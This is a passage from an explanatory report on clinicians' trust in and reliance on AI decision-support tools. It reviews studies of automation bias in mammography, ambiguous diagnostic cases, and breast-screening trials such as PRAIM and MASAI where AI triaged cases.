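When clinicians describe what they need from a model, they often ask about its record and limits before its certainty. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) draws on interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the developers had trained the model on, how many there were and whom they had left out, so they could judge whether it applied to their own patient. One wanted to know whether a model trained on patients at one stage of cancer would still suit a patient at the next.

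The clinicians also wanted accuracy figures that relate to a decision. One explained that a model with a high AUC can still be poor if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the clinical question. Others wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. The AI experts, not the clinicians, asked for uncertainty bands to alert clinicians to unusual cases. The clinicians may not have known to ask for them, since Mingels notes that many seemed to lack a deep understanding of AI.

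Giving clinicians more information does not always help. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, the amount of information did not affect how physicians rated an AI tool or how confident they were in it. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted actionable cues that suited the task and did not clutter the screen. The Dutch clinicians disagreed about pop-up warnings, and some expected colleagues to tire of them and stop reading them.

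The Danish screeners thought the model would need to show them when to trust it. A traffic light would be the simplest way to do this, but a green light doesn't show how often green has been wrong. A short track record could be more useful. For example, the screen could show, beside John's 83%, how many past applicants with a prediction between 80% and 90% went on to receive panic treatment, and how many the clinic turned away after the interview, which PrISM's probabilities leave out.

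## How do clinicians use a model when the case is unclear?

Clinicians often check a model's answer by seeing whether it agrees with their own view of the case. This is one of the main checks on a model, but it is weaker when clinicians are undecided and would most welcome help, because they have little to compare the answer with.

### When agreement stops being a check

Several of the 11 Thai radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described the same routine for chest X-rays. They study the image, form a preliminary diagnosis, look at the AI's output and then return to the image to compare. One radiologist said that if the AI flags the area she was already worried about, "then we're done". If it flags a different area, she examines that area again.

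This routine requires a preliminary diagnosis, which is easier to reach when the case is clear. The model's certainty is a separate matter, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Case clear to the clinician | Case unclear to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| **Model certain** | The clinician can compare the two answers, and a disagreement is a reason to look again | The clinician has no firm answer to compare with the model's |
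| **Model uncertain** | The clinician can decide without the model | Both lack information, so the case needs an interview, a test or a colleague's opinion |

The top right combination is the hardest, because the model offers a definite answer that the clinician cannot easily judge. Suppose a screener and a model each choose between two disorders, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the screener is right with probability c and the model with probability m, then:

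probability that both are right when they agree = c × m / (c × m + (1 − c) × (1 − m))

On clear cases, the screener might be right 90% of the time and the model 80%. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time. On unclear cases, where the screener does no better than chance (50%), they are right 80% of the time when they agree. That is the same as the model's accuracy alone, so the screener's agreement adds nothing.

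An undecided screener who follows the model will be right as often as the model is right on unclear cases. Following it is sensible if it is still right 80% of the time on these cases, but the model may also do worse on cases that people find hard. Agreement between the screener and the model is even weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely at the Danish clinic because the model learned from the clinic's own decisions.

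### Jane and Mark

A model can influence an unsure clinician in different ways, as it did with two of the fictional patients in the Danish interviews. One psychologist, P2, was somewhat undecided whether Jane's main problem was depression or social anxiety, and adopted the model's prediction of depression. The researchers who wrote the case also leaned towards treating depression first, so this was not a bad answer.

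However, P2 had little reason to rely on the model so early in the session, without any accuracy figures. The model's test data included 85 patients for whom it predicted depression and the clinic treated either depression or social phobia. The clinic treated depression in 72 of them (85%), which would have been fairly encouraging. But many of those patients probably had only one of the two problems, so the figure for patients like Jane could be much lower. P2 might also have accepted "social phobia" just as readily, but the interviews did not test this.

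Mark, who is afraid of bridges and heights, seemed difficult for a different reason. The psychologists usually rely on total questionnaire scores, and his were all low. The model predicted treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation showed that the main reason was his "yes" to a question about having a phobia. "Oh, didn't see that", said P3. P2 realised that checking the phobia questionnaire would have been a good idea. P1 found the plot of the prediction more helpful than the explanation.

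The model was more useful in Mark's case because it led the psychologists to a fact they could check in his record. With Jane, it weighed scores that P2 had already seen, and P2 had no independent way to tell whether it had weighed them correctly. Mark's case was also clearer than it looked, since his record contained a plain answer that people had missed. A screen that highlighted the "yes" might have helped just as much without any prediction.

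The trainee radiologists in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gave both kinds of reason for changing their minds. Before seeing the AI's output, they rated their confidence in each mammogram reading from 1 to 5. They later changed their classification in 23% of the readings rated 1 and 27% of those rated 2, but in under 4% of those rated 5. For 37% of the changes, they said the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, as with Mark. For 32%, they trusted the AI over their own judgement, as P2 may have done with Jane. The remaining changes had other or unclear reasons.

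Of all these changes, 61% brought the trainees closer to the experts' classification and 37% took them further from it. The study reports the reasons for the changes separately from their results, so it does not show whether trainees made better changes when the model highlighted a finding they had overlooked than when they simply trusted it. That comparison would be valuable because developers can design a model to highlight evidence.

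Other research also suggests that unsure clinicians are easier to sway. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies. In two of them, clinicians who were less confident in their own decision were more likely to switch when the AI disagreed. Switching is sensible if the AI is right more often than they are, so these findings alone do not show over-reliance.

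### Two ambiguous autism cases

People who are more easily swayed by a model do not necessarily trust it more. Ohmoto, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening for Autism*, asked 55 Japanese professionals who assess autistic children to judge two cases that expert clinicians had chosen because they were hard to diagnose. For each case, participants saw a short video of a child drawing an upside-down triangle on a tablet, graphs of the pen's movements, and the AI's verdict of "low risk" or "high risk". They knew that in earlier tests the AI had detected about 90% of children with autism and wrongly flagged none of the others, but they did not know the AI's confidence score for either child.

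The participants chose the same risk level as the AI in 51.8% of their 110 judgements, close to the 50% expected by chance. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in the AI's decision at 3.84 on average and their confidence in their own assessment at 2.45.

If these unsure professionals had simply adopted the AI's answer, they would have agreed with it far more often. But we can't tell how much it influenced them, because they all saw it before judging the videos and no group judged them without it. If they would have agreed with the AI only 30% of the time without seeing its answer, for example, then it influenced many of them.

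Participants who were more confident in their own assessment also trusted the AI more, by 0.301 points for each extra point of confidence. Unsure people may doubt the AI as well as themselves, or seeing the AI agree with them may have made people more confident in both. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because participants rated their own confidence only after seeing the AI's verdict.

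Among people of the same age, trust in the AI was 0.046 points lower for each additional year of professional experience, or about 0.9 points lower over 20 years. More experienced people are usually older, and trust rose slightly with age, although that effect could easily be due to chance. If both estimates are right, someone who is 20 years older and has 20 more years of experience would trust the AI only about 0.4 points less.

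Ohmoto and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity of the cases may have lowered trust, but they could not test this because their study included no clear cases for comparison. Average trust in these two decisions was about 3.8, almost the same as the participants' trust in information from AI generally (3.73). To measure the effect of clarity, researchers would have to show the same people several clear and several unclear cases, and preferably record their judgements before and after they see the AI's answer.

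Few researchers have studied how clinicians use a model when the case is unclear. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that case difficulty was the only situational factor the reviewed studies considered, and only a few of them did. Those few disagreed on whether explanations seem more or less useful when a case is hard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also notes that researchers often ignore difficulty when they measure reliance.

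### Is lower trust in hard cases justified?

Some clinicians say their trust depends on the type of case. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a survey of Swedish breast radiologists from late 2021. Of the 47 who replied, 25 would trust an AI's assessment of a mammogram to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 were uncertain and four had little trust. One commented that AI was fairly trustworthy on "easy cases" but much less so when breast tissue was harder to assess. This is one person's experience of older software, but it matches the Danish screeners' preference for clear cases.

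*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 survey of 57 acute care clinicians, found a larger difference. 75% would trust AI for stable ward patients, compared with 44% for undiagnosed emergency patients. But trust was also 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care, who may have a clear diagnosis. The clinicians may therefore have been responding to the danger of a mistake as well as to how unclear the case was.

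In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with AI advice that was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the advice 0.47 points less when they considered the case at least moderately difficult.

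Participants also trusted wrong advice less than right advice, but this difference was about 0.33 points smaller on harder cases. Difficulty may make clinicians more suspicious of the AI while making them worse at telling good advice from bad. The smaller difference on harder cases comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. Participants rated difficulty after seeing the advice, so wrong advice could have made a case seem harder. The analysis covered trust, not acceptance, and participants accepted half of the wrong advice despite trusting it less.

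Whether lower trust is justified depends on how well the model handles hard cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and how much medication to use to raise blood pressure. The study's model compares a patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death.

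Researchers estimated how 6,928 past patients would have fared under a model's recommendations. Overall, the model did better than the doctors who had treated them. In complex cases, where the reasonable treatments varied widely or several organ systems gave abnormal results, it did slightly worse than the doctors, although the difference could be due to chance. Its advantage was about as large for severely ill patients as for others. Doctors using this model would therefore have reason to be more careful when a case is complex, but not just because the patient is very ill.

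### How doctors used poor advice

Sivaraman and colleagues gave complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician decided up to six cases, one of them without AI. The others came with one of three kinds of AI advice. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| What the physicians saw | Chose a treatment rated optimal | Would have done so by always following the advice |
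|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw the single recommendation did best, even though it was usually poor. They did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their lead over physicians without AI could be due to chance.

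One reason is that they often adjusted the advice. When the advice was poor, 39% chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation, such as a little more fluid, compared with 26% of physicians who had not seen the recommendation. These nearby treatments were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. A few physicians said the AI had made them think harder, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me". But physicians also chose the exact recommendation more often after seeing it, and the increase was similar for good and poor advice, so they were relying on it too much in some cases.

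Danish screeners have less room to adjust a prediction, because there is no treatment halfway between depression and social phobia. The closest they can come is to leave the question open and ask Jane about both in the interview. The results also count against the proposal to show screeners a list of plausible treatments when the model is uncertain. Physicians who saw several options did about as well as those without AI, and one found it frustrating to get "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A list might still work better for planning an interview than for choosing a treatment immediately.

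### Where a model can save time

Clinicians trust a model most easily in clear cases, where they least need its advice. Sivaraman and colleagues chose complex cases partly because existing guidelines already settle most straightforward ones, so even accurate advice on those would change few decisions. Högberg and colleagues ask whether health services should accept a technology that is trustworthy only in easy cases, and how they would identify those cases.

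One argument for accepting it is that easy cases still take time. Suppose a screener receives 70 clear applications that take five minutes each and 30 unclear ones that take 20 minutes each. A model that could safely handle the clear ones would save 350 of the 950 minutes, giving the screener almost 12 extra minutes for each unclear application. That extra time would improve decisions about patients like Jane, even if the model gave no advice about them.

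Letting a model handle the clear cases alone works only if those cases really are clear. A clinic could test this by having two screeners separately read a sample of past applications without seeing the model's output. Where both confidently reach the same decision, the case is probably clear. For the remaining cases, the clinic could check how often the model gave a high-confidence answer, and how often those answers matched the decision made after the interview. If the model often gives high-confidence answers to these cases that turn out to be wrong, its confidence is a poor way to decide which applications can go unread.

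## Do clinicians keep to their limits when the model is wrong?

Most of the limits clinicians place on a model depend on someone noticing when it is wrong. In experiments, clinicians who could overrule a wrong model often failed to do so. In one, they accepted half of the model's wrong advice, even though they trusted that advice less than the right advice. Missed findings are the greatest concern, because nothing on the screen then prompts the clinician to look again.

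### Less trust, more agreement

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, asked 121 American clinicians to assess eight patients for strep throat, a bacterial infection that doctors often confirm with a test. The clinicians saw a short description of each patient and a photo of the throat. For the first four patients, they also saw the Centor score, a checklist that estimates the probability of strep from age and symptoms. For the other four, they saw a mock-up AI's answer, "positive" or "negative", with one of three kinds of supporting information.

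| Support | Trust, out of 7 | Agreement with the support | Patients without strep sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 4.95 | 42% | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 4.65 | 69% | 45% |
| AI with the visual signs that counted most | 4.62 | 63% | 51% |
| AI with similar past cases | 4.82 | 76% | 40% |

The clinicians trusted the AI less than the checklist, although the difference could be due to chance when the AI's advice came with similar cases. Yet they agreed with the AI far more often. Gomez and colleagues conclude that AI advice can influence people who believe they do not trust it.

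The comparison is somewhat unfair to the checklist. It gave patients who had strep only an 11–17% probability of having it, and the researchers counted a "negative" answer for these patients as disagreement with the checklist. But most people who believed a probability of 15% would answer "negative". The AI was also right about every patient, so clinicians who agreed with it were never wrong.

The clinicians' lower trust affected what they did next. They sent more patients without strep for a test when they had the AI, though again the increase was not statistically significant for the version with similar cases. They seem to have treated the AI's answer as a good guess to confirm before acting on it, which is roughly how many clinicians say they would use a model.

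In Choudhury and colleagues' study, nurses and physicians accepted the AI's wrong advice half the time, although they trusted it 0.77 points less than the right advice on a seven-point scale. They learned after each case whether the AI had been right, and they lost points for accepting bad advice. The average ratings don't show whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation were the ones who doubted it. Still, a clinic could not conclude from low trust ratings that its staff would reject bad advice.

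Most of these participants were nurses, who may have had little experience of making such diagnoses alone. Choudhury and colleagues contrast them with 223 dermatologists in another study, who judged skin images, relied fairly little on AI and followed it more when it was right. Clinicians may resist wrong advice better in their own speciality, although it has misled specialist breast radiologists in several experiments.

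### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the English breast screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first examined 60 mammograms without AI and decided whom to recall for further tests. Six weeks later they examined the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool, which marked suspicious areas and gave each a score from 10 to 100. Eye-tracking cameras recorded where they looked.

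The researchers deliberately included many AI mistakes. The AI missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms for 14 healthy women.

| Cases | Median share of right decisions without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women the AI flagged | 21% | 39% |

The median reader found about ten of the 14 cancers the AI missed when working without it, but the same readers found five or six when they used it. But they cleared more of the healthy women it wrongly flagged when they used it than when they didn't, so its false alarms did not mislead them in the same way.

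The eye-tracking offers a partial explanation. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. In remarks quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers argue that readers searched less and so overlooked cancers. But the difference is only about one fewer pause of the eyes every 30 seconds, which seems too small to explain the whole loss. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

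It is less obvious why false alarms would improve decisions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of the normal mammograms, on which the AI marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Readers may have taken the low scores to mean that the marked areas were not very suspicious, or they may have been worried about a different area that the AI had left unmarked.

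Another possibility is that the readers recalled fewer women the second time for reasons unrelated to any particular mark. They would then have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is the pattern in the table. They would also have found fewer of the cancers that the AI flagged, so those cases could help separate the two explanations. Detection changed more for the cancers that the AI missed, which suggests that the absence of a mark had some effect of its own.

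Taib and colleagues recommend that developers set their tools to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But a more sensitive setting would normally produce more marks, which take time to review. The median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

### A missing flag as a negative diagnosis

Some of the readers' response to an unmarked mammogram may have been reasonable. If a tool finds most cancers, its failure to mark one is evidence that there is none. The odds of cancer change as follows:

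odds after no flag = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of cancer, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If the AI flags nothing, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.028, which is a probability of under 3%. The reader might then sensibly decide not to recall the woman. But this assumes that the AI is as likely to miss a subtle cancer as an obvious one. If it mostly misses cancers that people also find hard to see, the absence of a flag should reassure the reader much less.

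Whether readers find more cancers overall depends on how often the AI misses one. If it misses 10% of cancers and readers find 32 percentage points fewer of those, their overall detection rate drops by 3.2 points. To make up for this, they would need to find about 3.6 points more of the cancers the AI flags. In the test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so they would need to find about 17 points more.

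AI can improve readers' overall performance. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, AI raised the sensitivity of junior trainees from 56.9% to 61.6% and that of senior trainees from 55.4% to 64.1%. Consultants' sensitivity rose by two percentage points, which could be due to chance. These averages include any cancers that readers missed because of the AI. A clinic could therefore find more cancers overall while missing some that its staff would have found without AI.

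Missing flags also influenced the trainee radiologists in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, who reread mammograms with AI. The AI found nothing in 1,460 of their 2,230 readings. The trainees changed their rating in only 79 of these readings, but 67 of those changes lowered the level of suspicion, nearly three quarters of all the downgrades in the study. The study does not report how many of these downgrades moved away from the experts' rating, so some may have been correct.

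However, the AI analysed only two-dimensional mammograms, while the trainees could also see tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. A trainee might see something suspicious in the layers and then discount it because the AI had found nothing in the flat image. A Danish screener could make the same mistake by discounting a problem that an applicant's own words suggested but the questionnaire scores did not show.

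The trainees changed only their confidence in 325 readings and changed their rating in 216. In 83% of the 325, they said this was because they trusted the AI over their own judgement. The AI had found nothing in 200 of the 325. Confidence usually rose, so a missing flag can make a clinician surer without changing the decision. A surer trainee may be less likely to ask a colleague, but a study that counted only changed decisions would not detect the rise in confidence.

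A triage tool that only brings cases forward never formally rejects anyone, so it meets the Danish screeners' condition that a model should confirm and not reject. But if clinicians read the unflagged cases faster or with less suspicion, a missing flag works as a negative diagnosis. The clinician still signs the decision, and the clinic's records would show an ordinary human judgement.

At the Danish clinic, a screener who saw that the model had not forwarded John might read his application expecting to find a reason to turn him away. The clinic would also need an automatic check for suicide risk before it let the model forward anyone. If that check raised no alarm, the screener might read the applicant's own account less carefully for signs of danger. Nobody has tested either effect on screeners, but a similar missing flag seems to have misled the radiologists.

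### Do experience and heatmaps help?

Explicit advice can also mislead readers when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists received advice, supposedly from an AI, that was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

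RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the AI's advice was right and less than 20% when it was wrong. For radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. The radiologists had advice for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done alone. The run of correct advice at the start probably made them more trusting, much as the Danish screeners came to trust their model after it had agreed with them a few times.

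Pesapane and colleagues tried to reduce this bias with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps, leaving at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. In half of these cases the radiologists saw the rating before deciding, and in the other half they decided first and could then change their minds.

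| Decisions that followed the altered rating | AI only | AI and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI rating shown first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| AI rating shown after the radiologist's own decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |

When the rating came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed the altered ratings in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with heatmaps. The two most experienced followed them in 30.0% of cases without heatmaps and about one in six with heatmaps.

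These reductions are large, but the heatmaps may not account for all of them. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last session, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had more practice with the AI. The effect is also smaller after statistical adjustment. With heatmaps, the odds of following a wrong rating shown first were 44% lower after adjustment, compared with about 62% lower based on the raw counts.

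The way the researchers created the mistakes may also have helped. They changed the rating the AI displayed, but the heatmap may still have reflected its original calculation. If so, a radiologist could notice the mismatch. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may make the mistake look convincing. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the AI's assessment but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more persuasive.

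The experiment also did not test heatmaps on cancers that the AI had missed altogether. A heatmap is unlikely to draw attention to an area that had little influence on the output. Other kinds of explanation may do more to make clinicians think. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found mixed evidence for highlighting methods but more consistent benefits from showing similar cases or contrasting explanations. In one study of just ten people, participants made better decisions when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. The Danish model could do something similar for Jane by showing the reasons for depression treatment beside those for social phobia treatment.

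The experiment also raises doubts about the popular safeguard of having clinicians decide before they see the AI's output. Many of the experienced melanoma clinicians Partridge interviewed wanted to work this way, and Pesapane recommends it to trainees. Yet his radiologists followed wrong ratings almost as often when they had decided first as when they had not. Recording the initial decision may still be worthwhile, because it lets a clinic see when the AI changed someone's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

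### When radiologists overrule the AI

Clinicians do not always defer to AI. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied what happens when AI replaces the first of two radiologists. Four second readers examined the mammograms of 220 women and could see the areas the first reader had marked. The researchers decided at random whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader which it was.

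When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Second readers also corrected mistakes in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. They had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes beforehand, which may have made them more sceptical and helped them catch errors.

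The result conflicts less with the evidence of automation bias than it seems to, because most of the extra corrections were of false alarms, and false alarms did not make Taib and colleagues' readers worse either. With AI and human first readers combined, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). This suggests that finding a missed cancer is harder than dismissing a false alarm, but with so few missed cancers the difference could be due to chance.

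Some of the AI's false alarms may also have been easy to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of those caused by large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those caused by harmless lumps. This could explain part of the difference in how often they corrected AI and human mistakes, even if they were not especially suspicious of AI.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, but none that a radiologist had flagged. In six of the 13 cases, they did not know that the mark came from an AI, so prejudice against AI can't fully explain the dismissals. Many of the cancers were small or subtle, and the AI's frequent false alarms may have made its correct marks easier to ignore. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The second readers' corrections did not make up for the AI's extra false alarms.

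False alarms can also mislead clinicians in some fields. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* found that readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in about three quarters of those where it raised a false alarm. Overall, their AUC still rose from 0.69 to 0.90 with AI. These readers were much weaker without AI, which may have left them less able to dismiss a false alarm.

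Doctors are not always more critical of advice when they know it comes from AI. In a randomised study, internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, 2026).

### From test sets to daily work

These experiments exaggerate how often clinicians face a wrong model. Two thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' test set had cancer, whereas Sossavi and colleagues assume a rate of 0.6% in ordinary screening. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 30 cancers, and an AI with 90% sensitivity would miss three of them. Far fewer cancers would be lost than one might expect given the fall from 71% to 39%.

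But the radiologist might be more likely to overlook those three. Participants in an experiment full of cancers and mistakes have reason to stay alert. In daily work, the radiologist would see thousands of unmarked mammograms that really were normal, and would have few chances to learn what the AI misses. In an editorial on the study, which Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

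The small number of readers makes the size of each effect uncertain. Pesapane and colleagues' figures for inexperienced radiologists come from two people, and Taib and colleagues' main result comes from ten people and 14 cancers. The fixed order of the sessions matters less for the missed cancers than for the heatmaps, because anything the readers remembered after six weeks should have helped them find the same cancers again. The readers also had little experience of using AI, which could have made them either more cautious or more easily impressed.

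Laboratory conditions differ from screening in other ways. No patient would suffer from a mistake, and the readers worked alone. Many screening programmes have a second radiologist who might notice a missed cancer, although one who saw the same AI output could make the same mistake.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that randomised trials have shown AI can improve detection in tasks such as mammography and colonoscopy. The evidence that relying on AI can harm performance comes from single studies or weaker designs, so Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs further research. The experiments do not show that AI makes mammography worse, or that clinicians would follow a wrong model in a third of their daily decisions.

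There is good reason to doubt that a clinician's presence is enough to catch a model's mistakes. Training may not solve the problem. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had learned about AI. Clinicians could also become less able to catch mistakes over time. In one colonoscopy study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used it routinely, although other changes during that period might explain the fall.

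A clinic can measure the effect on its own staff. The Danish clinic could have a model assess every application but hide the output from the screener for a random tenth of them, or about 380 a year at its 2024 volume. It could then compare how screeners treated unflagged applicants with and without the output. If they invited 60% of these applicants when the output was hidden but only 45% when they could see it, seeing the output would be leading them to reject an extra 15 in every 100. Hiding the output would also mean that the clinic interviewed some people it would otherwise have rejected, and it could find out how many of them it was able to treat.

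## What happens when a programme lets a model sort its cases?

Several health services have already let a model sort real patients. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where radiologists who used a model found at least as many cancers as those who did not. There is much less evidence on what happened to the people the model classed as low risk, especially outside breast screening.

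### Mammograms that two radiologists still read

In the German and Swedish screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram separately. If either finds it suspicious, radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, found three ways of adding AI to this routine. The AI can mark suspicious areas, replace one of the readers, or determine how many radiologists read a mammogram, if any.

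Radiologists in PRAIM, a German study, handed the least over to the model. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use AI software from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of the two used the software.

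The software has two features. The first labels an examination "normal" if the model rates it highly unsuspicious, and the radiologist sees this label before reading. The second is a safety net for the examinations the model rates most suspicious. The radiologist first reads these without help. Only if the radiologist considers the mammogram unsuspicious does an alert appear, marking the area in question and prompting the radiologist to reconsider. When the model is not confident either way, the radiologist sees no label or alert.

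| In the AI group | "Normal" label | Safety net alert |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Radiologists followed it | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| Radiologists overrode it | 5.2% | 51.8% |
| Recalls | 1,905 after overriding it | 541 after following it |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |

Overriding the label here means sending the examination to a discussion anyway. Some of the radiologists who did so were not using the software and had therefore not seen the label.

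Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 1% of those recalled despite a "normal" label. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists dismissed had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with slightly fewer recalls. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The comparison is also less reliable than a randomised one, because some radiologists used the AI software for examinations labelled "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the control group, and the researchers had to change their analysis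 to correct for it.

The label changed how radiologists worked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a label or alert. This saves time but could make them miss cancers, as the absence of a flag seems to have done in the experiments on automation bias.

The study allows a rough check because the model also assessed the control group's mammograms, without showing those radiologists the result. Among examinations the model classified as normal, radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 in the control group. The label may have made radiologists in the AI group less careful, but they recalled slightly more of these women than radiologists in the control group did, and the comparison rests on only 45 cancers in groups that the radiologists had partly chosen.

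Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled "normal". Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. In the AI group, the programme would have avoided 1,905 recalls and missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers. The true number missed could be higher, because radiologists who read these examinations quickly may have overlooked other cancers that had not yet been found.

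### One reader instead of two

MASAI, a Swedish trial, used a model's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but low-risk ones no longer got a second reading. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

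The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are found after a screening examination that missed them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last examination. They are the most direct evidence of harm to women whom a programme wrongly cleared.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
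| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of less than 20%, so the system passed their test. The trial is good evidence that using AI in this way does not lead to many more interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces their number.

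The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. But sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers, so harmless early cancers cannot explain the whole increase.

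The trial does not isolate the effect of triage, because the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. These marks may have helped them find more cancers, while working without a second reader may have made them miss some. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group in which the AI chose the number of readers but showed no marks.

The comparison also covers all the women in each group, so radiologists could miss more cancers in low-risk women and still miss fewer overall if they missed fewer in high-risk women. The trial therefore supports the system as a whole, but it can't show whether the women who lost a second reader would have been better off with two.

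### Replacing one of the readers

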